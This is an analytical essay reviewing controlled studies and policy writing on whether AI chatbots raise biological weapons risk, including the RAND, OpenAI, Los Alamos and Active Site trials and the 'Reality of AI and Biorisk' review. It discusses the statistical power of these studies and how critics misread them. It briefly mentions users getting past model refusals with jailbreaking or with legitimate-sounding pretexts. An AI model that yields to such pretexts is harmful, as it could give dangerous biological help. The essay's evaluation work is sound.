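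The other laboratory experiment was much smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless human protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model and one without it succeeded on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

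If the model made no difference, its group would still be at least two people ahead on the first attempt about one time in four by chance. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the final totals don't show what people could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues did not claim to have proved anything about the size of the effect. In early practice runs, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button that their machines didn't have. The o1 model did not have this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

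The team argued that studies like theirs should stop aiming for statistical significance and focus on recording where people fail and why. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis shows how useful such records can be. But governments still need to know how large the effect is, and only large trials of suitable difficulty can measure it.

### The Blocker Principle after the trials

The sceptics were right that access to information is not enough for complete novices. More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks, with or without a model, even though they had a laboratory, the materials and internet access. This result supports Lentzos and colleagues' general picture of the work as a difficult craft.

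The evidence does not support the stronger idea that information hardly matters. 1a3orn had imagined a case in which 99.9 per cent of the difficulty lay in something other than knowledge, but in the DNA task, around half the people who began went wrong on a question of knowledge. They could get the facts they needed but did not know how to apply them to the materials in front of them. A chatbot that answers such questions correctly gives beginners help they can't easily get from a textbook, though the models of 2025 often failed to answer them correctly.

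The trial also undermined some assumptions about which skills are tacit. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants with only the internet managed it. Producing the virus was much harder than the researchers had expected. A general claim that "tacit knowledge" protects the public obscures how much the difficulty varies between tasks.

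Nobody has tested Montague's barrier, because a trial in which novices check whether a pathogen spreads would be unethical. The barrier is still a reason to doubt that chatbots will let small groups design new pandemic pathogens, but it is much less reassuring about known viruses.

The case is different for people with some training, who have already overcome part of the practical barrier. Batalis thought that a chatbot would only make a scientist's routine work faster. The twelve scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) mostly described it that way, saying they used AI for writing, figures and data analysis and found it of limited use in hands-on work. But they were working in their own fields and had colleagues to ask. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts may benefit when they use AI to work in a neighbouring field. Hong and colleagues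 thought that experts could also gain more because they recognise wrong answers and know what to ask next.

Missing information is most likely to be the main obstacle for a biologist who has never worked with viruses. Such a biologist can also read the scientific literature, so this case could satisfy the Blocker Principle but not the Principle of Substitution. Neither laboratory experiment can settle this, because Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience and Los Alamos recruited only people with none.

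## How critics cited the first controlled studies

Sceptics had been asking for studies with control groups, and two appeared in January 2024, some 18 months before Active Site's laboratory trial. RAND and OpenAI each compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Within three months, critics of the 2023 warnings were citing both studies. The critics' citations can be checked the way 1a3orn checked the GovAI paper's, by following them back to their sources.

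### RAND's fifteen teams

Mouton and colleagues had 27 researchers from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific play non-state attackers in teams of three. Each team had seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four scenarios.

The main comparison involved twelve teams. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model that RAND called "LLM A", and one also had "LLM B". RAND wanted each team to include a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew language models. Eight specialists in biology or security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and RAND combined the biological and operational scores into one viability score.

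The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 points and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. No team wrote a plan good enough to use.

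The 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. This is decent evidence against a large benefit. Even a gain of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan only to 4.3, and a plan that scores 4 on RAND's scale still has multiple flaws.

RAND learned less about untrained people like those in the 2023 warnings. Two extra teams that knew little about biology or language models had access to a model, and their plans came last and third from last. No similar team worked with the internet alone, so the results don't show whether the model helped. Another extra team, whose members were skilled at jailbreaking, got the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to diligent reading of scientific papers, not to the model. Only four specialists scored that plan, and they skipped the formal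 discussion after which the other plans lost more than half a point on average. With a similar deduction, it would have come second.

RAND did not name the two models, so readers cannot tell whether either was open-weight. Both had safeguards, and LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. RAND did not test any fine-tuned model or any model with its safeguards removed.

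### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI individually tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, a closed model, so each comparison was between two sets of 25 people.

Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release, and typically took about three hours. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody learned a complete method. Gryphon designed the tasks, and its experts marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. Gryphon had also supplied 18 of the participants and two of the eight markers in RAND's study, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

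The average gains with GPT-4, in points out of 10, were:

| Measure | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 did not save people time or make the tasks seem easier to them. The biologists used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and lost time trying to get around its refusals. This may be why the biologists gained more, but they also knew more about what to ask, and the trial cannot separate the two explanations.

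None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers who run many tests are likely to find some "significant" results by luck, so they usually require stronger evidence from each test. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction. It did not specify which group it meant, but the biologists' gain was more than three times the students'.

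Critics attacked the correction for multiple comparisons. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarised their objection as a claim that the results would have been significant without it. OpenAI's footnote makes a narrower claim, about total accuracy. The footnote does not prove that GPT-4 helped, because unless the researchers had chosen total accuracy as their main measure in advance, picking it out afterwards is the kind of mistake the correction is meant to prevent. But it does show that the result was close to significant. OpenAI's researchers thought the research version of GPT-4 "may increase" experts' ability to get information about biological threats.

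### What 25 people per group can detect

The smallest benefit that OpenAI's trial could reliably have found depends on the number of people in each group. With n people per group and a standard two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the smallest difference that a trial will detect 80 per cent of the time is about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual bar for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin that gives an 80 per cent chance of clearing it.

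With 25 people per group, the formula gives about 0.8 standard deviations. A benefit that large would put the typical person with a chatbot ahead of 79 per cent of the people without one. Smaller benefits would often go unnoticed:

| True benefit, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with 25 per group | People needed per group for an 80 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 394 |
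| 0.5 | 41% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 26 |

If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, the trial could reliably detect only a true gain of at least about 1.2 points. It would miss a true gain of 0.88 points, the improvement measured among the biologists, about half the time.

OpenAI used one-sided tests, which detect only an improvement and lower the threshold to about 0.7 standard deviations before any correction. But it tested five measures on five tasks for two groups, and correcting for all 50 comparisons would raise the threshold to about 1.2.

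The scoring probably also made small gains harder to see. Participants who missed a preliminary step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer. OpenAI reasoned that failure at a basic step would make the rest useless, but Walsh pointed out that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

RAND's sample was smaller still. Mouton and colleagues wrote that it could have detected a change of about one point in viability. But a measured difference of about one point would only just have been statistically significant, so the study would have missed a true benefit of that size about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the models would have had to raise viability by around 1.4 points. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the small sample might explain the lack of significance, and wrote that their results "do not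 and could not disprove the existence of risk".

### The essay that announced an about-face

In April 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, described an "about-face" among experts in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*. It said experts had alarmed policymakers in 2023, then studied the matter more closely and concluded that language models do not significantly enhance anyone's ability to carry out a biological attack. ITIF drew the lesson that governments should not regulate too early.

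ITIF quoted a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2023) as an example of the early alarm. It illustrated the later calm with quotes from RAND, OpenAI and *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a paper by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up.

| Source | ITIF's version | The original |
|---|---|---|
| NTI | "Experts broadly agree" that "these capabilities" are likely to pose some risk, quoted in a passage about chatbots | The same words about AI tools for biology in general, after a sentence about experts' disagreement over the level of risk |
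| RAND | Current models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor | No statistically significant difference in the viability of plans |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy | The same words, then a warning that the uplift is "not large enough to be conclusive" |
| NSCEB | Models do "not significantly increase the risk" of a bioweapon | The same words, after "At this time" |

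The NTI quotation makes the experts of 2023 look more united than they were. Omitting the first three words of the NSCEB quotation turns a judgement about the models of January 2024 into a general one. ITIF quoted OpenAI accurately but left out the uncertainty, and used the study to support the commission's statement. The study is weak support for that statement because it could detect only very large effects and its researchers thought GPT-4 might help experts.

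RAND bears some of the blame for the misleading version of its own result. Walsh attributed almost the same words to its final report and press release, and thought they might be an overstatement because the study had tested only planning. RAND was more careful in the abstract, writing that the models "did not measurably change the risk", which leaves room for a change too small for twelve teams to reveal. But in the key findings, Mouton and colleagues went from finding no significant difference to stating that attack planning was beyond the models' abilities. They had some further evidence for this, having read the chat logs and found nothing that gave the teams with a model a meaningful advantage.

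ITIF wrongly claimed that RAND had essentially reversed the tone of its earlier assessment. In the October 2023 report, Mouton and colleagues had left the practical effect to future research, and RAND published that research in a January report. When it came out, the news site DailyAI quoted Mouton warning that later models might be able to close the knowledge gap.

ITIF also treated tests of 2023 models as refuting forecasts about later models, such as the one Amodei gave Congress. Opinion later shifted toward greater concern. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology. That December, RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), whose title states the opposite of the sentence ITIF had quoted.

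ITIF's practical advice is still sound despite these mistakes. It recommended that governments strengthen biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses, which makes sense whether chatbots add a lot of risk or none.

### Footnote 4

Academics made a subtler version of the same error. In their paper on marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that open models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the information is also on the internet. In a footnote, they added that two recent studies, by RAND and OpenAI, had found that access to language models "does not significantly increase access to information" needed for an attack, compared with the internet.

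A statistician would correctly take "significantly" to mean that the studies could not distinguish the difference from chance, but most other readers would take it to mean that the difference is small, which the studies did not establish. The phrase "found that access does not" adds to the confusion by presenting a null result as a finding of no increase.

The footnote also misdescribes what RAND measured. RAND's specialists graded attack plans, whereas OpenAI's tasks were about finding information. OpenAI made the same mistake when it wrote that RAND had concluded that models do not increase access to information.

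Kapoor and colleagues were more careful with the incomplete studies that pointed the other way, which they said did not on their own show that open models increase the risk. The same caution applies to concluding from two small null results that the models add no risk. The final step of their checklist asks analysts to state their uncertainty, but the footnote gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

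The footnote is worded with more certainty than the paper needed, but this matters little for its main argument that existing research is insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. Two small trials with inconclusive results support that argument.

Kevin Esvelt, whose team had run both of the exercises that had no internet-only group, gave one of the best short summaries. In *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, slides published by a California Assembly committee, Esvelt (2025) wrote that the OpenAI trial found no significant increase, but that "evidence of equivalence is also not significant". To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter and then show that the true difference is very probably smaller, which is much harder than failing to find a difference. Esvelt's slide wrongly gives participants one hour each,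 when they typically took three. Esvelt also concedes in the slides that the claim of small uplift was "(arguably) true" in early 2024.

### From closed models to open ones

After citing these results, ITIF concluded that banning open-source language models "would have been a severe overreaction". But neither study had compared an open-weight model with a closed one. OpenAI had tested a closed model, and RAND had tested two unnamed models with their safeguards in place. Kapoor and colleagues referred only to "language models" in their footnote, but they attached it to a sentence about open models, so a reader could easily apply the results to open models too.

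ITIF could have defended the leap by pointing out that GPT-4 was more capable than the open-weight models of early 2024. If the best model available gave people little help, a weaker one would probably have given them less, even without safeguards. I think this is a good argument about the models people could download at the time.

 It depends on how far open models lag behind, though, and on whether refusals had held down the measured benefit.

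The biologists in OpenAI's trial used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, so they are the closest in either study to users of an open-weight model. They also had the largest gains, which is a reason for caution about applying results from models with safeguards to models without them. Mouton and colleagues wrote that models without safeguards might be less capable for now, but that future versions could be both more capable and less restricted. By August 2025, when OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on biology questions, the results for GPT-4 no longer set an upper limit on what a downloaded model could do.

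## The December 2024 literature review, "The Reality of AI and Biorisk"

At the end of 2024, the RAND and OpenAI trials were almost the only public studies that had compared chatbots with the internet. That December, Aidan Peppin, Sara Hooker and eleven co-authors posted *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which reviewed those trials, earlier exercises and separate research on specialised biological software. They asked whether the evidence justified the attention that governments and AI companies were giving to biology. They concluded that existing studies were "nascent, often speculative in nature, or limited" in method and transparency, and that current AI models "do not pose an immediate risk".

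Three authors, including Peppin and Hooker, worked at Cohere, and a fourth worked at Mistral AI. Both companies release the weights of some of their models. Of the other nine, two were at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and seven were at universities, including Kapoor and Bommasani, who had led the marginal-risk paper. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the GovAI paper that 1a3orn had criticised, commented on the draft.

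### Two routes to harm

Peppin and colleagues examined the two threat models that people in AI policy discuss most. In one, a language model helps someone gather information and plan an attack. In the other, a biological design tool helps someone create a new toxin or make a pathogen more harmful. Sandbrink had drawn the same distinction in a June 2023 essay, which the reviewers did not cite.

"The Reality of AI and Biorisk" uses a "biorisk chain", based on Sandberg and Nelson's work, to compare chatbots that supply information with biological design tools. In this chain, someone forms a harmful intention, turns it into a biological idea, turns the idea into data such as a genome, makes a living organism from the data, grows and tests it, and finally releases it. Chatbots help mainly near the start, and design tools help while the work is still on a computer.

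The reviewers also mentioned, more briefly, that an AI system that writes code might direct an automated laboratory and that a chatbot might help a novice work out why an experiment failed. They found no public experiments on the first possibility and few on the second.

### Four studies of chatbots

For chatbots, they tabulated four studies:

| Study | Participants | Internet-only comparison | Result, as the reviewers recorded it |
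|---|---|---|---|
| MIT classroom exercise | 9–12 | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 | Not specified | Yes | Minor uplift, statistical significance unclear |

Most of the review's criticisms were right. The MIT exercise had no baseline, the other studies had fairly small samples, and Anthropic had not fully reported its methods. Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four studies, so the studies were less independent than they looked. Every group in the RAND study that used a chatbot also had internet access, and none of the studies tested anything beyond information and planning.

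"The Reality of AI and Biorisk" is less careful in its summary. Its table caption states that every study with an internet comparison found "a non-significant increase in risk". But according to the table's entry for Claude 3, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether that result was significant, and RAND's teams with a chatbot scored slightly lower than those without one. The review also describes OpenAI's sample as more than twice the size of RAND's, but RAND scored plans written by teams, and its main comparison included only twelve of them.

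In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn had followed the citations in a single policy paper. Peppin and colleagues surveyed a whole field and by then could draw on controlled studies. They also covered design tools and the stages after planning, which 1a3orn had mostly discussed through analogies.

"The Reality of AI and Biorisk" leaves out the Llama 2 hackathon, although Kapoor and Bommasani had scored it for marginal risk earlier that year. Including the hackathon would not have changed the conclusion, because it had no control group. But it was the main exercise with an open-weight model whose refusals had been removed, and the review does not discuss whether such models are more dangerous than closed ones. Its conclusion covers "publicly available" models, both open and closed.

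The reviewers also did not assess the companies' unpublished tests, which 1a3orn had tried to weigh. Peppin and colleagues cited Anthropic's 2023 post only as an example of a company that tests its models. A literature review can reasonably rely on public evidence, but doing so limited what the reviewers could conclude about the danger. A month later, the *International AI Safety Report* described growing evidence that general-purpose AI lowers some barriers to biological and chemical weapons for both novices and experts. It added that key evidence remains confidential to prevent misuse.

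### Does weak evidence show that the risk is low?

The review supports its statement about the literature well. The studies were few, small and often speculative. Such weak evidence can't establish whether the models of 2024 posed an immediate risk, and if the studies found none, that is a reason to do better ones.

Peppin and colleagues moved quickly from writing that the existing evidence "suggests there is not statistically significant uplift" to writing that access to current chatbots "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack compared with the internet. Kapoor and Bommasani had made the same mistake in their earlier paper, in a footnote on the same two trials.

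The null results did deserve some weight. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that chatbots give a moderate benefit of half a standard deviation, and a 70 per cent chance that they give none. A trial with 25 people per group would miss the moderate benefit 59 per cent of the time. If there were no benefit, it would find nothing 95 per cent of the time. After one null result, the chance of a moderate benefit should therefore be:

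(0.30 × 0.59) ÷ (0.30 × 0.59 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.21

A second null result from a trial of the same size would reduce it to 14 per cent, about half the starting figure, but someone who was worried at 30 per cent might well still be worried at 14.

"The Reality of AI and Biorisk" makes a better argument that does not depend on the trials, which is that planning is only an early step in a biological attack. It cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. These come from Esvelt's 2022 testimony to the US Senate, which was itself a warning about pandemic viruses, and an unpublished paper by Righetti. Righetti's later model estimated that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus, though the two figures may cover different groups.

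This argument was also untested. The reviewers wrote that they knew of no empirical study linking the information people get from chatbots to the later steps of an attack. They were assuming that the later steps would hold people back, much as the people they criticised had assumed that information would help. The reviewers' assumption held up for complete novices, since more than nine in ten participants in Active Site's laboratory trial failed with or without a chatbot.

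The review is less reassuring about people with some training. It includes a table, adapted from a 2018 report by the US National Academies, that rates the barrier to producing a known virus as "medium" and lists the requirements as common laboratory skills and basic equipment. For someone who already has these, a lack of information may be a significant obstacle.

"The Reality of AI and Biorisk" opens its conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It may be extraordinary to claim that chatbots will cause a pandemic, but it is ordinary to claim that a knowledgeable tutor helps people with technical work. A government deciding whether to worry needs to know how far this is true of work on weapons, and the studies published by December 2024 were not enough to determine that.

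### Biological design tools

Nobody had run an uplift trial on design tools, so Peppin and colleagues looked at how well the tools work in ordinary science. Their main example was AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Several studies had found that its predictions worked less well than laboratory measurements for drug discovery. One explanation was that AlphaFold learns patterns in data and cannot account for conditions such as temperature and acidity.

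"The Reality of AI and Biorisk" also argued that only skilled people can use the tools effectively, so the danger comes mainly from governments and experts. It predicted slow and unpredictable progress because the biological data needed for training is expensive and often private.

These are reasonable grounds for doubting that the tools of 2024 could design a new pathogen, but they are indirect. Trouble with drug discovery does not show how a tool would perform on a harmful task, which might be easier or harder. The reviewers also noted that no one was known to have used a biological tool to cause harm, but this is weak evidence because biological attacks of any kind are so rare.

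Since then, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND have produced a Global Risk Index for the tools themselves. According to Marshall and colleagues, it assesses each tool's capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that the index identified more than 1,100 tools released since 2019.

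Lee and colleagues, also at RAND, tested the reviewers' assumption that design tools need expert users. They gave seven language models, some open-weight and some closed, the ability to browse the web and run software. When asked which tool suited a particular function, many models answered about 80 per cent of the questions correctly. Every model did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario.

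The researchers then had the models operate two tools, one that predicts how viruses escape immunity and one that designs proteins. The models could often run them, but most were inconsistent, and many failures came from mishandling data or working without supervision. Giving a model more biological detail did not reliably help. The leading closed models frequently refused risky requests, or a filter blocked the requests. These safeguards would be less of an obstacle for someone using downloaded weights.

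The study included no human novices and covered only the early stages of using the tools, so it did not measure how much a language model would help an untrained person design anything. It still weakens the reviewers' case for treating the two threat models separately. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that the division is blurring because language models can now operate biological tools for their users. A novice who could not run a design tool might ask a chatbot to run it, and an expert might save time by doing the same.

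### RAND's counter-argument

In June 2025, Brent and McKelvey challenged "recent claims that current models pose minimal biosecurity risk" in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They argued that existing assessments wrongly assumed that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and that companies' tests overlooked ways a model can help both novices and skilled people.

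Brent and McKelvey's main historical example was Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who carried out a bombing in 2011. He had no scientific training but used online sources to teach himself to make explosives. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, they thought his work was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. His notes described repeated problems and how he dealt with them. They concluded that people can break supposedly tacit skills into parts, and that a language model can explain many of those parts in words.

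They then questioned the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and the closed models ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. They reported that all three gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus, their test case for other viruses.

Defenders of the review can answer that Brent and McKelvey only showed again what chatbots can say. They judged the models' answers, but did not have novices follow them in a laboratory or compare those novices with a control group using the internet. Brent and McKelvey claim in their title that risk has increased, which their dialogues could not measure. The MIT exercise had the same limitation two years earlier.

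Breivik's case also supports both sides. If an amateur could learn difficult technical work from written sources, then tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many sceptics believe, which counts against the reviewers' confidence in practical barriers. But he did it without a language model, so the case is also evidence that the internet was enough for someone that determined, and it doesn't support the claim that chatbots add much. One success is also a poor guide to how often people succeed, and Breivik was working with chemicals, not living organisms.

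Defenders can also cite the Active Site trial, whose participants used newer models and gained little in the laboratory. Brent and McKelvey could reply that a terrorist as persistent as Breivik is nothing like the average volunteer in an eight-week trial. This is a problem for the sceptics, because a trial of 153 ordinary novices can't provide much evidence about one person in a million.

Peppin and colleagues cannot defend their conclusion about "current" models by saying that models have since improved, because all three models that Brent and McKelvey tested were available when the review came out. The newest model in the review's table of studies was Claude 3, from March 2024. The review applied evidence on slightly older models to the ones people were using.

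Brent and McKelvey's results are less alarming about open weights than their paper's title suggests. The University of Virginia commentary reports that they found users could get help from models by giving legitimate-sounding reasons for their questions. If that worked on the closed models too, being able to download Llama gave attackers little they couldn't already get, at least until companies improved their safeguards.

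Later writers have sometimes blurred what the two papers disagree about. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about a protein-design tool, contrasts them in a passage on biological tools, although Brent and McKelvey tested chatbots. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a newspaper's transcripts of chatbots giving dangerous advice, then quotes the review's conclusion to show how quickly things have changed. The transcripts are alarming, but they also lack a baseline.

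### The peer-reviewed version

The review appeared in June 2025 in the proceedings of FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, less than two weeks after Brent and McKelvey posted their paper. Peppin and colleagues still wrote that current models posed no immediate risk and that harm from AI in biology was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". They still warned that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility of such harm.

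The revised version of "The Reality of AI and Biorisk" includes newer evidence. It explains that the review covers only two threat models to keep the work manageable, and its first recommendation now includes biology and risk-management expertise. The section on laboratory help discusses newer systems instead of OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI had reported that its "deep research" system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was approaching or exceeding human performance on several biology tests. Both citations lead to documents about older models, so a reader who follows them may not find the evidence.

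The most important omission is the results of SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting, on which the leading model had already outscored the great majority of expert virologists. The published version of "The Reality of AI and Biorisk" cites the test as one possible way to study whether chatbots help with laboratory work, but does not report the results. The reviewers could fairly have objected that it was only a written test, but the results were the strongest new evidence against their conclusion.

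### What became of the recommendations

Peppin and colleagues made three recommendations to researchers and governments:

- Study the whole chain from an idea to an attack, with help from biologists and risk specialists, instead of only testing what models know.
- Concentrate on models built or trained for biology, rather than on all general-purpose models.
- Develop more precise threat models and realistic experiments with proper controls, and avoid requiring tests that lack a sound basis.

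Researchers have made the most progress on experiments. The laboratory trials by Active Site and Los Alamos, and the written trials by Zhang and colleagues and the AI Security Institute, all had control groups. But Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there had been few public, systematic attempts to measure uplift in working laboratories. Experts at a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that limits in the data and tests still made it hard to set credible baselines or track changes over time.

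Research on the whole chain has advanced mainly through Righetti's risk model rather than experiments. Active Site's participants never had to join the laboratory steps together. Researchers can't ethically test the final stages with a dangerous pathogen, so assessments of some links will always depend on judgement.

The advice to concentrate on biological models was partly right. Design tools did deserve more study, and the Global Risk Index and the RAND experiments have provided some. But the largest measured gains for novices have come from general-purpose chatbots, on written tasks. The recommendation could cover some of these, because it includes language models trained to perform well on relevant biological tasks. But a regulator who read the phrase "rather than all general purpose AI models" literally would have missed them.

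The reviewers' employers matter most for this recommendation. Some worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell general-purpose models, and the recommendation would direct scrutiny elsewhere. The nine authors who worked for neither company also agreed to it, and it was easier to defend in December 2024, before trials found gains from ordinary chatbots.
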